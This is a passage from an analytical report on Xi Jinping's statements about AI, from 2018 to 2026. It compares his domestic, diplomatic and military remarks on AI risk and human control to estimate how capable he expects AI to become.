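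The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 describes AI's risks as "hard to foresee", and Xi had used this wording before, too. When he launched a campaign in 2021 for Party members to study the Party's history, he spoke of risks and challenges both foreseeable and "hard to foresee" (难以预见), as Hunan Daily quotes him, referring to everything that might lie ahead for the Party.

"Controllable" is even more common. At the blockchain session Xi wanted "secure and controllable" (安全可控) technical support for applications, and at the quantum session he wanted key fields to be autonomously controllable. In 2019 he instructed the organisers of China's annual cybersecurity week to value security and control alongside open innovation (坚持安全可控和开放创新并重). A Sichuan University collection of his remarks on the internet lists the instruction by title. None of these remarks suggests that he feared blockchains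 or quantum computers would disobey people.

### Dangers Xi describes more gravely than AI

Xi often speaks about danger. The Party's 2020 anthology of his remarks on risks and emergencies contains about two texts for each month it covers. A 130-page part on major risks in general is followed by a 24-page part on public health alone. The editors emphasized public health because they were working during the pandemic.

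Xi's gravest warnings are about the survival of Party rule. In an article that also ran in China Youth Daily (2021), he explains that he keeps telling officials to think about the worst case so that the whole Party will remember an ancient saying: in safety, don't forget danger; in survival, don't forget ruin; in order, don't forget chaos (安而不忘危，存而不忘亡，治而不忘乱). He also recalls warning in October 2015 that a major risk the country could not withstand might threaten national security and interrupt progress toward moderate prosperity.

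At the public-safety session of February 2025, Xi told officials to put the country's political security first and to protect the regime, the system and its ideology. The Politburo had also put political security first in a collective statement in November 2021. The South China Morning Post quotes the same three items from that statement, along with a pledge to defend against "infiltration and subversive acts". The statement listed technology security after political, economic and social security. Party leaders put political security first as a matter of doctrine and would do so even if they were terrified of AI, so AI's lower place is almost no evidence about what Xi expects from it.

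Biological threats make a more informative comparison, because doctrine doesn't require him to rank them above AI. In 2021 he said that biosecurity affects people's lives, the country's lasting order and the continued development of the Chinese nation (中华民族永续发展). He called it a force that influences "and even reshapes" the world order (影响乃至重塑世界格局的重要力量), and asked for a "people's war" against biological risks. The official English text, *Build a Strong National Shield Against Biosecurity Threats* (Xi, 2023), is milder. It says "might affect and even reshape the global landscape", and keeps the reference to a people's war against Covid-19 but drops the call for one against biological risks in general.

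The 2025 AI readout contains nothing comparable about human lives or the future of the nation. If Xi had expected superhuman AI within a few years, we might expect him to describe its stakes at least as gravely as those of biosecurity. The difference is some evidence that, as of April 2025, he didn't expect this. It isn't strong evidence, because in 2021 he was dealing with a pandemic that had killed millions of people worldwide, and AI had caused no such disaster. If he speaks this gravely only after a disaster, he might not do so about AI until it caused one, whatever he expected.

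Xi speaks less dramatically about finance, but with the same concern about risks that can spread. At an August 2021 meeting of a Party commission, where preventing major financial risks was one of two topics, he said that finance is the core of the modern economy and bears on both development and security (关系发展和安全), according to a summary. He used nearly the same formula about the online environment in 2025. He evidently uses it to mark a subject as important, and it doesn't indicate how advanced the subject is.

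### What Xi has said only about AI

Three of Xi's remarks about AI have no counterpart in the texts on other subjects. He quoted Hawking in 2018, and in July 2026 he raised the question about thinking machines and demanded permanent human control.

Xi first used the phrase "technology escaping control" about several future industries together, and he has applied "double-edged sword" to other frontier technologies as well, so neither phrase is on the list.

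The last two remarks are about a machine that might act for itself, and Xi doesn't speak of every automatic technology this way. Blockchain programs, for example, run without anybody's approval and can be very hard to stop. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that existed only as such a program, to take about $50 million in digital currency. Its makers couldn't simply switch it off. In 2019 Xi spoke to the Politburo about blockchain and, as far as Xinhua reported, asked for safeguards and self-discipline but not for human control. So his demand for human control over AI is probably more than a phrase his staff attach to any automated system.

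This gives the frontier reading some support that his general warnings don't. Xi, or whoever drafts for him, seems to think AI poses a different kind of danger from other technologies because it can take over some of people's thinking and deciding. He could believe this without thinking AI is more dangerous than an epidemic.

However, none of the three remarks comes from a study-session readout. The table compares warnings in the same format, and in that comparison the only unusual thing about the AI warning is the word 前所未遇.

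We have one reasonable comparison for the Hawking remark, the full text of Xi's January 2026 speech on future industries. In that speech he discussed several other advanced technologies with the Politburo at length and didn't suggest that any of them might be the worst thing to happen to humanity. This makes it more likely that in 2018 he had a reason to say it about AI in particular, even if the reason was only that a famous physicist had said it. We have no similar comparison for the July 2026 remarks. We would need a full speech to foreign guests on another dangerous technology, such as genetic engineering, to tell whether Xi asked for human control because of the nature of AI or because of his audience.

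## What Xi tells foreign audiences

Xi was speaking to foreign guests at the July 2026 Shanghai conference when he asked for AI to "always" stay under human control. He may have chosen those words because of what he expects from AI or who was listening. His remarks to foreigners since 2018 help to separate these explanations, because he has talked to them about AI many times and usually said little about danger.

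### Letters to conferences and trade fairs

Xi did not attend the first World AI Conference (WAIC), which opened in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, but he sent a letter. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018) reports that Li Qiang, then the city's Party secretary, read it aloud. *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (China Daily, 2018) gives its contents in Chinese and English. Xi wrote that AI was giving the economy new momentum and profoundly changing how people work and live. He added that countries needed to cooperate on the "new issues" it raised in law, security, employment, ethics and government (法律、安全、就业、道德伦理和政府治理). The word for "issues", 课题, is also the ordinary word for a research topic, so the sentence sounds more like a list of topics to study than a warning.

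Six weeks after the letter, when Xi talked to the Politburo about most of the same subjects, he quoted Stephen Hawking's warning about powerful AI. Someone who read only the letter would have badly underestimated how seriously he was prepared to talk about AI in 2018. In the letter he was offering foreign companies and researchers exchanges of technology, data and access to markets, so a quotation about the end of humanity would have been out of place.

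Xi has written to at least six other events on AI or the "smart" industries. The first was a trade fair in Chongqing in August 2018, according to China Daily's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to Smart China Expo* (2018). On 16 May 2019 he wrote to two conferences. He told the one in Tianjin that AI is having far-reaching effects on economic development, social progress and global governance, according to China Daily's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to World Intelligence Congress* (2019). China Daily's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to 2019 Smart China Expo* (2019) reports that he listed almost the same areas in his letter to the next Chongqing fair that August.

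His other letter of 16 May 2019 went to a conference on AI and education in Beijing. China Daily's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to int'l conference on AI, education* (2019) quotes him on the need to train people who are creative and can work in teams. China Daily's *Technologies expected to help bolster education* adds that he saw societies entering an "intelligent age". He described this age in the same phrases about human-machine cooperation that he had used with the Politburo the previous October, so his staff were using the same wording for foreigners and officials.

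Xi makes bigger claims in the two letters he wrote after ChatGPT's release. In June 2024 he wrote that AI would have a profound impact on "the progress of human civilization", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to World Intelligence Expo 2024* (2024). In September 2025 he wrote that AI was reshaping industry worldwide and should be an international public good, according to the ministry's *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulatory Letter to the World Smart Industry Expo 2025* (2025). Neither of the ministry's accounts mentions any risk.

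The absence of any mention of risks in Xi's September 2025 letter congratulating a trade fair tells us almost nothing about his opinion. Little more than four months earlier, he had told the Politburo that AI brought risks never encountered before. City governments organise these fairs to attract business, and a letter of congratulation would not normally discuss risks.

Xi did not speak at WAIC in person until 2026. Vice-premier Liu He spoke at the opening in 2018, and Li Qiang, who had read out Xi's letter and was by then premier, gave the keynote in 2025. Wang (2025), in *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, reports that the 2025 audience also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, who compared AI to a tiger cub that makes a cute pet until it grows up. So before Xi came, the conference had already given a prominent place to someone who fears superhuman AI.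 That audience would not have been startled by a sentence about losing control and might have found its absence odd.

### The G20 in 2020 and BRICS in 2023

The full texts of Xi's summit speeches to heads of government show where he places AI among his other subjects. In November 2020, he addressed the G20, the group of the largest economies, by video. *Together, Let Us Fight COVID-19 and Create a Better Future* (Xi, 2020) listed AI with 5G and smart cities as technologies that the pandemic had helped to spread and that opened new paths for growth.

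Xi attributed the problems he named in that speech to the digital economy as a whole. He listed jobs, taxation and the effects on vulnerable groups, then other countries' concerns about data security, privacy and ethics. On AI itself, he asked for more dialogue and proposed a meeting to advance the G20 AI Principles, non-binding guidelines the group had adopted in 2019. These remarks fit step 1 of the scale, where AI is a technology as important as electricity. They also show that Xi wanted international talks on AI two years before ChatGPT, so his later proposals were not necessarily a reaction to it.

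Xi's first known warning about AI to foreign leaders after ChatGPT's release came in August 2023, at the Johannesburg summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He said AI could bring "huge development dividends" but also contained risks and challenges, according to China Daily. He did not say what the risks were. The members had agreed to set up an AI study group. He wanted it to help them fend off risks and write governance standards with "broad-based consensus", to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable".

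The first three adjectives are the slogan he has used with Chinese officials since 2018. He adds a fourth, "equitable", which suits an audience of developing countries worried that rich countries will keep AI to themselves. The passage also contains the phrase about consensus that later appeared in the Politburo readout of April 2025. The phrase had therefore been diplomatic language for twenty months by then, and did not begin with the Global AI Governance Initiative.

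### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering in Beijing of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In his speech he did little more than name it and offer to work with other countries on the healthy, orderly and secure development of AI. The warnings are in the Initiative's text, which the government issued separately.

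The document begins with AI's influence on the economy and on "the progress of human civilization", a phrase that Xi's letter also used eight months later. It then mentions risks that are hard to foresee. Its proposals include testing AI systems according to how risky they are, giving developing countries a greater say, and discussing an international governance body under the United Nations. It also objects to drawing ideological lines and to obstructing other countries' AI development, a complaint about American export controls.

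The Initiative asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, to improve the accuracy of data, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi used the Chinese wording of that last clause, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, word for word in Shanghai in July 2026.

The word "always" in the Shanghai speech is weaker evidence for the frontier reading because the whole clause was nearly three years old. Xi's drafters could have copied it from the Initiative, the government's best-known document on AI, regardless of what he thought by 2026. In the Initiative, the clause appears between a request for accurate data and a request for systems that inspectors can audit, so it reads as one of several requirements of good engineering.

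The clause is meaningful despite its age. Somebody in the government thought in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, that human control of AI needed stating, and Xi put his authority behind the document. But he seems not to have made the point himself until 2026. He doesn't make it in the 2024 and 2025 summit speeches discussed below.

### Rich countries, poor countries and WAICO

At the G20 in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, Xi worried about who would benefit from AI. He said in *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (Xi, 2024) that AI must be for good and for all, "not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (富国和富人的游戏). He recalled that China had promoted a UN resolution on helping countries build AI skills, and invited G20 members to the next WAIC.

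Elsewhere in the Rio speech, Xi asked for better systems for monitoring, early warning and handling of financial risks (金融风险监测、预警、处置体系). Five months later he asked the Politburo for a very similar system for AI. His drafters therefore already had this wording in Rio, but they used it for financial risks and not in the speech's passage on AI. Xi had also dealt with the subject of control two days earlier, when he and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

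In 2025 China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi promoted on 1 November at the APEC meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. In his remarks there, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future* (Xi, 2025), he said that AI was "opening new horizons for humanity" and was very important for shaping the future. He hoped WAICO would provide the world with public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He also offered to help spread AI literacy and narrow the gap between those who have AI and those who don't.

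In the same passage, Xi asked that AI be "beneficial, safe and fair". Premier Li used the same three words at the G20 in Johannesburg three weeks later, according to RTHK's *Premier makes AI appeal at G20 summit* (2025). Chinese leaders had also used them at home. The readout of the April 2025 Politburo session opens with them (有益、安全、公平) and ends with "safe, reliable and controllable". For APEC, the drafters used the first, gentler slogan and omitted the one containing "controllable". When Xi listed the world's worsening challenges at Gyeongju, he named climate change, food security and energy security, but not AI.

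WAICO was founded in July 2026. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement with China just before the Shanghai conference. In his speech there, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and spoke of preventing "historical injustice in AI". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains that Japan, Britain, India and others have joined. He thinks Xi wanted to show the developing world that China is a reliable partner.

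The organisation Xi described at Gyeongju would spread AI and agree standards for it, which would suit a useful technology that too few countries have. A government that feared superintelligence might well want an international organisation to contain it, and that organisation would need powers that states dislike giving away, such as inspecting data centres or halting a dangerous training run. Xi asked for no such powers. This slightly favours the industrial reading, though a leader who did fear superintelligence might still start with training courses and shared standards because 29 countries would sign nothing else.

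### Eight years of remarks in one table

The table leaves out the letters of August 2018 and 2019.

| Occasion | Benefit claimed | Risk named | Proposal made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to WAIC, September 2018 | New momentum for the economy | "New issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and government | Exchange technology and data, open markets |
| G20, by video, November 2020 | New paths for growth, with 5G and smart cities | None for AI alone; jobs, privacy and ethics for the digital economy | A meeting on the G20 AI Principles |
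| BRICS, Johannesburg, August 2023 | "Huge development dividends" | "Risks and challenges", unspecified | A study group, common standards |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 (government document) | Progress of human civilization | Risks that are hard to foresee | Testing by risk level, human control, talks at the UN |
| Letter to the Tianjin expo, June 2024 | Progress of human civilization | None | Cooperation on development and governance |
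| G20, Rio de Janeiro, November 2024 | The good of all humanity | AI as a "game" of the rich | More international governance |
| Letter to the Chongqing expo, September 2025 | Better lives, stronger industry | None | Coordinate strategies, rules and standards |
| APEC, Gyeongju, November 2025 | "New horizons for humanity" | None named; AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" | WAICO |
| WAIC, Shanghai, July 2026 | New engine of world growth | Misuse, loss of control | Laws, monitoring, human control |
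| Talks with Trump, Washington, September 2026 | AI "for good" | Misuse, AI outside human control | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| APEC chief executives, Shenzhen, 18 November 2026 | A source of growth | None in his passages on AI | Partnerships in science and technology |
| APEC leaders, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | An engine of growth | None | An open ecosystem, broad use of AI |
| Talks with Trump, Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | None reported | Safety risks, AI outside human control | Closer communication |

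Xi promises growth or progress nearly everywhere but mentions dangers only some of the time, so the right-hand columns vary much more than the left. His warnings also don't build up steadily. The remarks from 2023 to 2025 alone would suggest that he was losing interest in AI's risks, but adding those up to September 2026 would suggest that he was becoming alarmed.

### Two descriptions of AI on one day

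Xi described AI twice in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter*, his remarks to APEC's leaders, Xi (2026) called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He wanted the leaders to encourage the broad application of AI and use it to upgrade their industries. The remarks contain no warning about AI, though four months earlier he had called for measures against loss of control. He applied the word "secure" to the movement of data across borders, not to AI.

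Later that day he met Trump. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the two countries should coordinate to "guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua published the two texts only hours apart, and Xi's opinion of AI can hardly have changed in that time, so the difference must come from whom he was talking to and what he wanted from them.

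That is the cleanest comparison in his remarks on AI, because the speaker, city and date are the same. It shows that Xi can leave AI's dangers out of a speech on a day when he has them in mind. The lack of a warning in an earlier speech, at Gyeongju or in Rio, is therefore very weak evidence that he wasn't concerned.

The speech to chief executives the day before follows the same pattern. In *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, Xi (2026) listed large AI models among the region's achievements, next to its billion-dollar start-ups, and asked for cooperation that would turn innovation into growth. He called China a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for factory robots, driverless cars and delivery drones. He said breakthroughs in new technologies were coming faster and profoundly affecting global development, but the hard questions he drew from this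 were about whether economies should be open or closed. AFP's report in The Standard opens with the growing pressure on world powers to deal with AI's risks, yet it quotes no warning from Xi. AFP would presumably have quoted one if he had given it.

Xi also had a practical reason to avoid discussing AI's dangers that week. The United States had just tightened its controls on advanced chips, targeting both smugglers and Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Washington argues that advanced AI in Chinese hands threatens national security. Telling Asian leaders that AI could escape control would have helped make the case for restricting it. Xi instead asked them for "an open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation. He had used the same four adjectives about the digital economy at the G20 in 2020.

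### How far the audience explains the wording

Xi gave no warning about AI in most of the letters or at three APEC appearances, and in 2018 he gave the grave version of his remarks to the Politburo. This is evidence against the idea that he warns foreigners in order to look responsible and speaks more plainly at home, although that idea would explain his remarks in Shanghai.

The purpose of the meeting is a better guide to what Xi says about AI. In Johannesburg the leaders had just agreed on an AI study group, in Shanghai the subject was AI and its governance, and with Trump it was a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In each case Xi had a reason to say what the risks were. At the G20, APEC and trade fairs, where the main business is the economy and trade, he talked about growth. Rio doesn't fit this pattern well, because his passage on AI there was about governance but named only the danger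 of inequality.

If the audience matters this much, a fair test of whether Xi's views have changed should compare remarks to the same audience. Xi asked for AI to be safe when he addressed APEC leaders in 2025, but not when he addressed them in 2026, which is the opposite of what growing alarm would produce. His G20 speeches of 2020 and 2024 show no growth in alarm either. His remarks to WAIC changed a lot, from "new issues" in 2018 to loss of control in 2026, although the 2018 remarks were in a short letter, which has less room for detail than a speech. With American presidents, the subject moved from nuclear weapons in 2024 to AI in general in 2026.

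Xi has become more willing to discuss control of AI at meetings where it is on the agenda, but he hasn't raised it at others. We should expect that from a leader who regards control as one policy issue among many. It is slightly less likely from one who thinks machines may soon surpass people, because he would see the danger as affecting trade and growth too. But such a leader might also raise control only with the government whose companies were building the most powerful systems.

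Xi had already raised the possibility of technology escaping control in his January speech to the Politburo, so he didn't make up the concern for foreigners in Shanghai. But the audience can explain why he discussed it so prominently and at such length there, and why he said nothing similar in his speech to Chinese scientists nine days earlier.

### A dialogue with two names

Ng and Chan report that China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two countries formalized the dialogue in Washington that September, and each then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both accounts.

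| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

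The two texts match line by line, so they describe one agreement, and "SI" in the first must mean what "AI" means in the second. The hotline makes this even clearer, because if "SI" meant only superhuman machines, the two governments would have nothing to report on it yet.

The American headlines *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) both relayed the White House's account of what had been agreed. Mint went further. In a box of machine-written answers beside its story, it said the new term reflected "both leaders' views" on how AI was evolving and on its advanced capabilities, though nothing in the story supported that.

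The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but added that AI technologies were still developing, so all parties could discuss the question and "seek consensus in light of the latest situation". The ministry treated the name as unsettled and was in no hurry to settle it. Two days later Beijing spoke more warmly of the talks themselves, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

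The main evidence that Xi accepted the term is Trump's word, which had already been unreliable on Xi's position that week. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". In Washington, Xi then described what may be a different policy, saying that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control.

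### Why a borrowed term is weak evidence

Even if Xi did tell Trump he liked the name, he may have said so to please him. People accept each other's vocabulary in negotiations because it pleases the other side without conceding anything. Trump had thought of the name himself, and Xi wanted several things from him that autumn, including lower tariffs and fewer restrictions on chips.

The same summit produced an example in the other direction. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted by The Korea Times, the two countries agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. The phrase closely resembles Chinese official prose, and Xi repeated it at length in Shenzhen as the new definition of the relationship. Trump's staff let it in because Beijing cared about it and they didn't, so hardly anyone would conclude that Trump had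 adopted a Chinese theory of great-power relations.

It isn't even clear which way the evidence would point. A leader who expected superintelligence might object to using the word for chatbots, since he would need it later for the real thing. A leader who had never thought about the matter would have no reason to object. Using invented numbers again, suppose there is a 50% chance that Xi would accept Trump's term if he expects superhuman systems, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. His acceptance would then raise an analyst's estimate that he expects such systems from 20% to about 24%.

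China's refusal to use the term in its own documents is just as uninformative about Xi's beliefs. 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") appears in its laws, its national plans and the name of the conference in Shanghai. Two months before the summit, China had also persuaded 29 countries to join a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Renaming the field to suit an American president would have been inconvenient and slightly humiliating, however capable Xi expected AI to become.

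### What the November meeting added

The Shenzhen meeting did not settle the dispute. Xinhua's report of 19 November uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, while Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, spoke to CNBC the next day about decisions that "SI" makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents the two together. It also quotes Xi's sentence with "security risks" where Xinhua's English report has "safety risks", a common problem in translating 安全, which can mean either.

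In Xinhua's account, Xi's sentence on AI comes after trade, drugs, illegal immigrants and online fraud, and just before Taiwan. Its second half repeats the clause from the 2023 Initiative that he had now put to Trump twice in two months. The repetition shows that he wanted AI on the agenda with the Americans, but the clause should still count as only one piece of evidence of what he expects from the technology.

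On the American side, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's English report mentions no such agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

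BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though BigGo is a news aggregator, so the report warrants some caution. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, with strong interest on both sides, but not what the word meant. Trump uses the word for every kind of AI, so we can't tell whether he and Xi discussed machines that surpass people.

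## AI in Xi's military speeches

Xi has more reason to be concrete about AI when he addresses the military as chairman of the Central Military Commission than when he opens a conference. Officers need some idea of what machines will be able to do before they can buy weapons, train crews and write war plans. If he expects AI to outthink human commanders within the careers of people now serving, there might be some trace of that in what he tells them to prepare for.

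In his public remarks to the armed forces, Xi asks for unmanned weapons, better networks and quicker use of new technology. None of his requests requires AI above step 2 of the scale, systems that replace much human work. But armies keep secrets, so the lack of more ambitious requests is weaker evidence of what he expects than it would be in a speech about the economy.

### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

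Chinese military planners divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization (机械化) means equipping forces with engines, armour and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) means connecting those forces through sensors, satellites and computers, so that a ship can fire at a target that a distant aircraft has found. Intelligentization (智能化) means building AI into weapons, command and supply, so that machines do some of the recognizing and choosing.

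An ordinary tank belongs to the first stage. A tank that has satellite navigation and receives pictures from a drone belongs to the second, and one that can drive itself across a field and pick out enemy vehicles belongs to the third.

The third stage, intelligentization, has no obvious upper limit. A program that predicts when a truck's gearbox will fail would count, and so would a machine that planned whole campaigns better than any general. Xi also uses the word for civilian industry, where it often means little more than automated factories. His calls for the army to speed up intelligentization therefore show that he wants it to use more AI, but not how capable he expects AI to become.

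### The Congress reports of 2017 and 2022

The reports that the general secretary delivers to the Party Congress every five years are the most authoritative texts in which Xi discusses AI in war, but they are collective documents. Xi opened the 2022 report, *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi 2022), by saying that he was speaking on behalf of the Central Committee. Jiang Jinquan, the head of the Party's Central Policy Research Office, said in an official briefing that the leadership had asked more than 4,700 people inside the Party for their opinions on the text, in two rounds, and collected over 8.5 million comments online. The military passages therefore show what the leadership was willing to tell the army, and only indirectly what Xi expects.

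The table compares the military sections of the two reports. The 2017 Chinese text comes from China Daily's bilingual edition, and the 2022 Chinese text comes from CSIS.

| | October 2017 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The three stages | Mechanization "basically achieved" by 2020, with major progress in informatization | Integrated development of all three (机械化信息化智能化融合发展) |
| Intelligentization | Speed up the intelligentization of the military (加快军事智能化发展) | One of the three stages, and a feature of the wars to be studied (信息化智能化战争) |
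| Forces to build | "New combat forces" (新型作战力量), not described | "Unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" (无人智能作战力量), and a larger share of forces for new domains (新域新质作战力量) |
| Networks | Better joint operations based on the network information system | Coordinated development and use of that system |
| Dates | 2020; basic modernization by 2035; "world-class" forces by mid-century | The army's centenary goals in 2027 |
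| Date for intelligentization itself | None | None |

The official English translations obscure some of this. In 2017 the translators wrote "speed up development of intelligent military", which could be misread as a call for more intelligent soldiers. In 2022 they rendered 智能化 as "the application of smart technologies" in one paragraph and as "intelligent" in another, so English readers can't tell that the term is the same.

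AI takes up more of the 2022 report than of the 2017 one. In 2017 it had nine characters in a list that also covered training and joint operations. In 2022 it appeared in three places, and for the first time the leadership named something to build with it. The Strategist's *Xi’s CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022) treats the change as important and links the whole report to the leadership's sense of crisis about a worsening international environment. Takagi, in *Xi Jinping’s Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, presents intelligentization as the means by which China hopes to turn its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), into a "world-class" army. It is certainly one of the means, but in the same section of the 2022 report Xi also calls for reform, joint training, modern logistics, better military colleges and a campaign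 against corruption.

Drones are a likelier influence on the 2022 report than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released six weeks after Xi delivered the report. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour in Nagorno-Karabakh, and by October 2022 both sides in Ukraine were flying them every day. A general who had watched those wars would want unmanned forces quickly, whatever he thought about superintelligence. The next Congress is due in 2027, so these two reports can't yet be compared with a Congress report written after ChatGPT's release.

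The order to study "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it (特点规律) supports the frontier reading better than anything else in the two reports. Xi's drafters evidently thought that AI might change war enough to require new principles, which the army had not yet worked out, and they set no limit on what officers might discover. But if the order is a prediction that machines will take over warfare, its context is rather conservative. The drafters put intelligent warfare together with informatized warfare, which armies have been fighting since at least the Gulf War of 1991. Immediately afterwards they asked for new strategies and tactics for a "people's war" (人民战争), a Mao-era doctrine of mobilising the population. The paragraph ends with winning "local wars" (局部战争), meaning limited ones.

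The dates are even weaker evidence of how capable Xi expects AI to become. The 2017 report sets a goal of "world-class" forces by the middle of the century. That goal is relative to other armies, so Xi could set it whether he expected the best army of 2049 to consist of soldiers with good communications equipment or of machines whose actions no human could follow.

### Speeches to the military delegation, 2024 to 2026

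China's legislature meets every March, and Xi attends a session with the deputies from the armed forces. Several deputies speak, then he does, and Xinhua issues a readout. These speeches are closer to working instructions than the Congress reports are, and Xi gave all three discussed here after ChatGPT's release.

In 2024 Xi spoke about "strategic capabilities in emerging areas" (新兴领域战略能力). Xinhua's *Xi stresses deepening reform to comprehensively enhance strategic capabilities in emerging areas* (2024) lists cyber defence, the application of AI and the use of unmanned forces among the deputies' topics. Xi then discussed the sea, space, cyberspace and, last, intelligent technology. The English report omits his sentence on intelligent technology, but the Chinese readout includes his call for better coordination of major projects in the field and more use of advanced results (要加强智能科技重大项目统筹实施，加大先进成果应用力度).

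The sentence is about management. It implies that large AI projects existed and that Xi thought they were badly coordinated, or that their results were slow to reach the troops. He may have known a great deal about what the projects were for, but the readout doesn't show it. It also doesn't record him using the ordinary word for AI (人工智能), which appears only in the list of topics the deputies discussed.

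Foreign coverage made more of the speech. Yang (2024), in *Xi Jinping Sees AI, Unmanned Tech Boosting Military's Capabilities*, relied on analysts who thought that Xi's phrase "new quality combat capabilities" (新质战斗力) pointed to AI and intelligent warfare, and perhaps to fleets of unmanned ships and submarines. The phrase is broader than that, and would also cover a better rocket or a cheaper satellite, though the analysts may well be right about the army's plans. Xi modelled it on his broad economic slogan, "new quality productive forces", and asked for the two to strengthen each other. Chinascope's *Xi Jinping* also narrows his meaning, by translating the capabilities he wanted as "military strategic capabilities". The Chinese doesn't contain the word "military" there, and Xi connected these capabilities with economic development as well as war, for instance by mentioning the marine economy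 in his sentence on the sea.

Xi also told the deputies to aim for breakthroughs at many points (多点突破) by combining technologies from different fields. Like his advice on future industries, this would be odd from someone convinced that a single invention would decide everything. It is only slight evidence for the industrial reading, because he could have privately told a smaller group to concentrate on one breakthrough.

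Six weeks later Xi created a new branch of the armed forces, the Information Support Force, to build and run the army's networks, which is work for the second stage of modernization. The decision suggests that he thought this stage was far from finished. He could still have had large ambitions for the third stage, since AI in weapons and command posts depends on such networks.

In March 2025, Xi called for the military to complete its five-year plan on time. Xinhua's *Xi calls for successful conclusion of five-year plan for military development* (2025) leads with that demand, and in the Chinese readout he ties the plan to the army's centenary goal. The first topic it lists from the deputies is pooling resources for weapons testing. Xi was concerned with whether the army would deliver what it had promised, a common worry in defence ministries that has little to do with how capable AI will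 become.

By March 2026 Xi's subject was loyalty, and Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026) does not mention AI. Xi said that the armed forces had no place for anyone disloyal to the Party. In Xinhua's Chinese report, he gives the reason that soldiers hold the guns. Attendance at the meeting may explain this emphasis. In 2024 Xinhua named four members of the Central Military Commission there besides Xi, but in 2026 its English report named only one, Zhang Shengmin.

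Xi also said in 2026 that modern weapons must be in the hands of "politically committed personnel", the clearest remark about control in the three speeches. He was afraid that officers might misuse good weapons or turn them against the Party, and apparently not that officers would lose control of the weapons. If he had expected machines to make many of the decisions in war, he would have had reason to mention controlling the machines too. But he was speaking during a purge, when any leader would have been thinking about officers.

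The army's AI programme continued while Xi talked about loyalty. A few days after the speech, the delegation's spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, explained how the military would spend the year's defence budget of 1.94 trillion yuan, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). His first item included the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, in the words of the 2022 report. His second was to build forces for new domains on a large scale and make them ready for combat (规模化、实战化). The second item goes further than anything Xinhua's English report attributes to Xi that week, but it is Zhang's statement and we shouldn't quote it as Xi's.

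### What officers write and Xi does not

Other Chinese military texts are bolder than Xi's speeches. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Some officers have gone much further. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that they were discussing a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. Commanders would then have to leave many decisions to machines or lose to an enemy who did.

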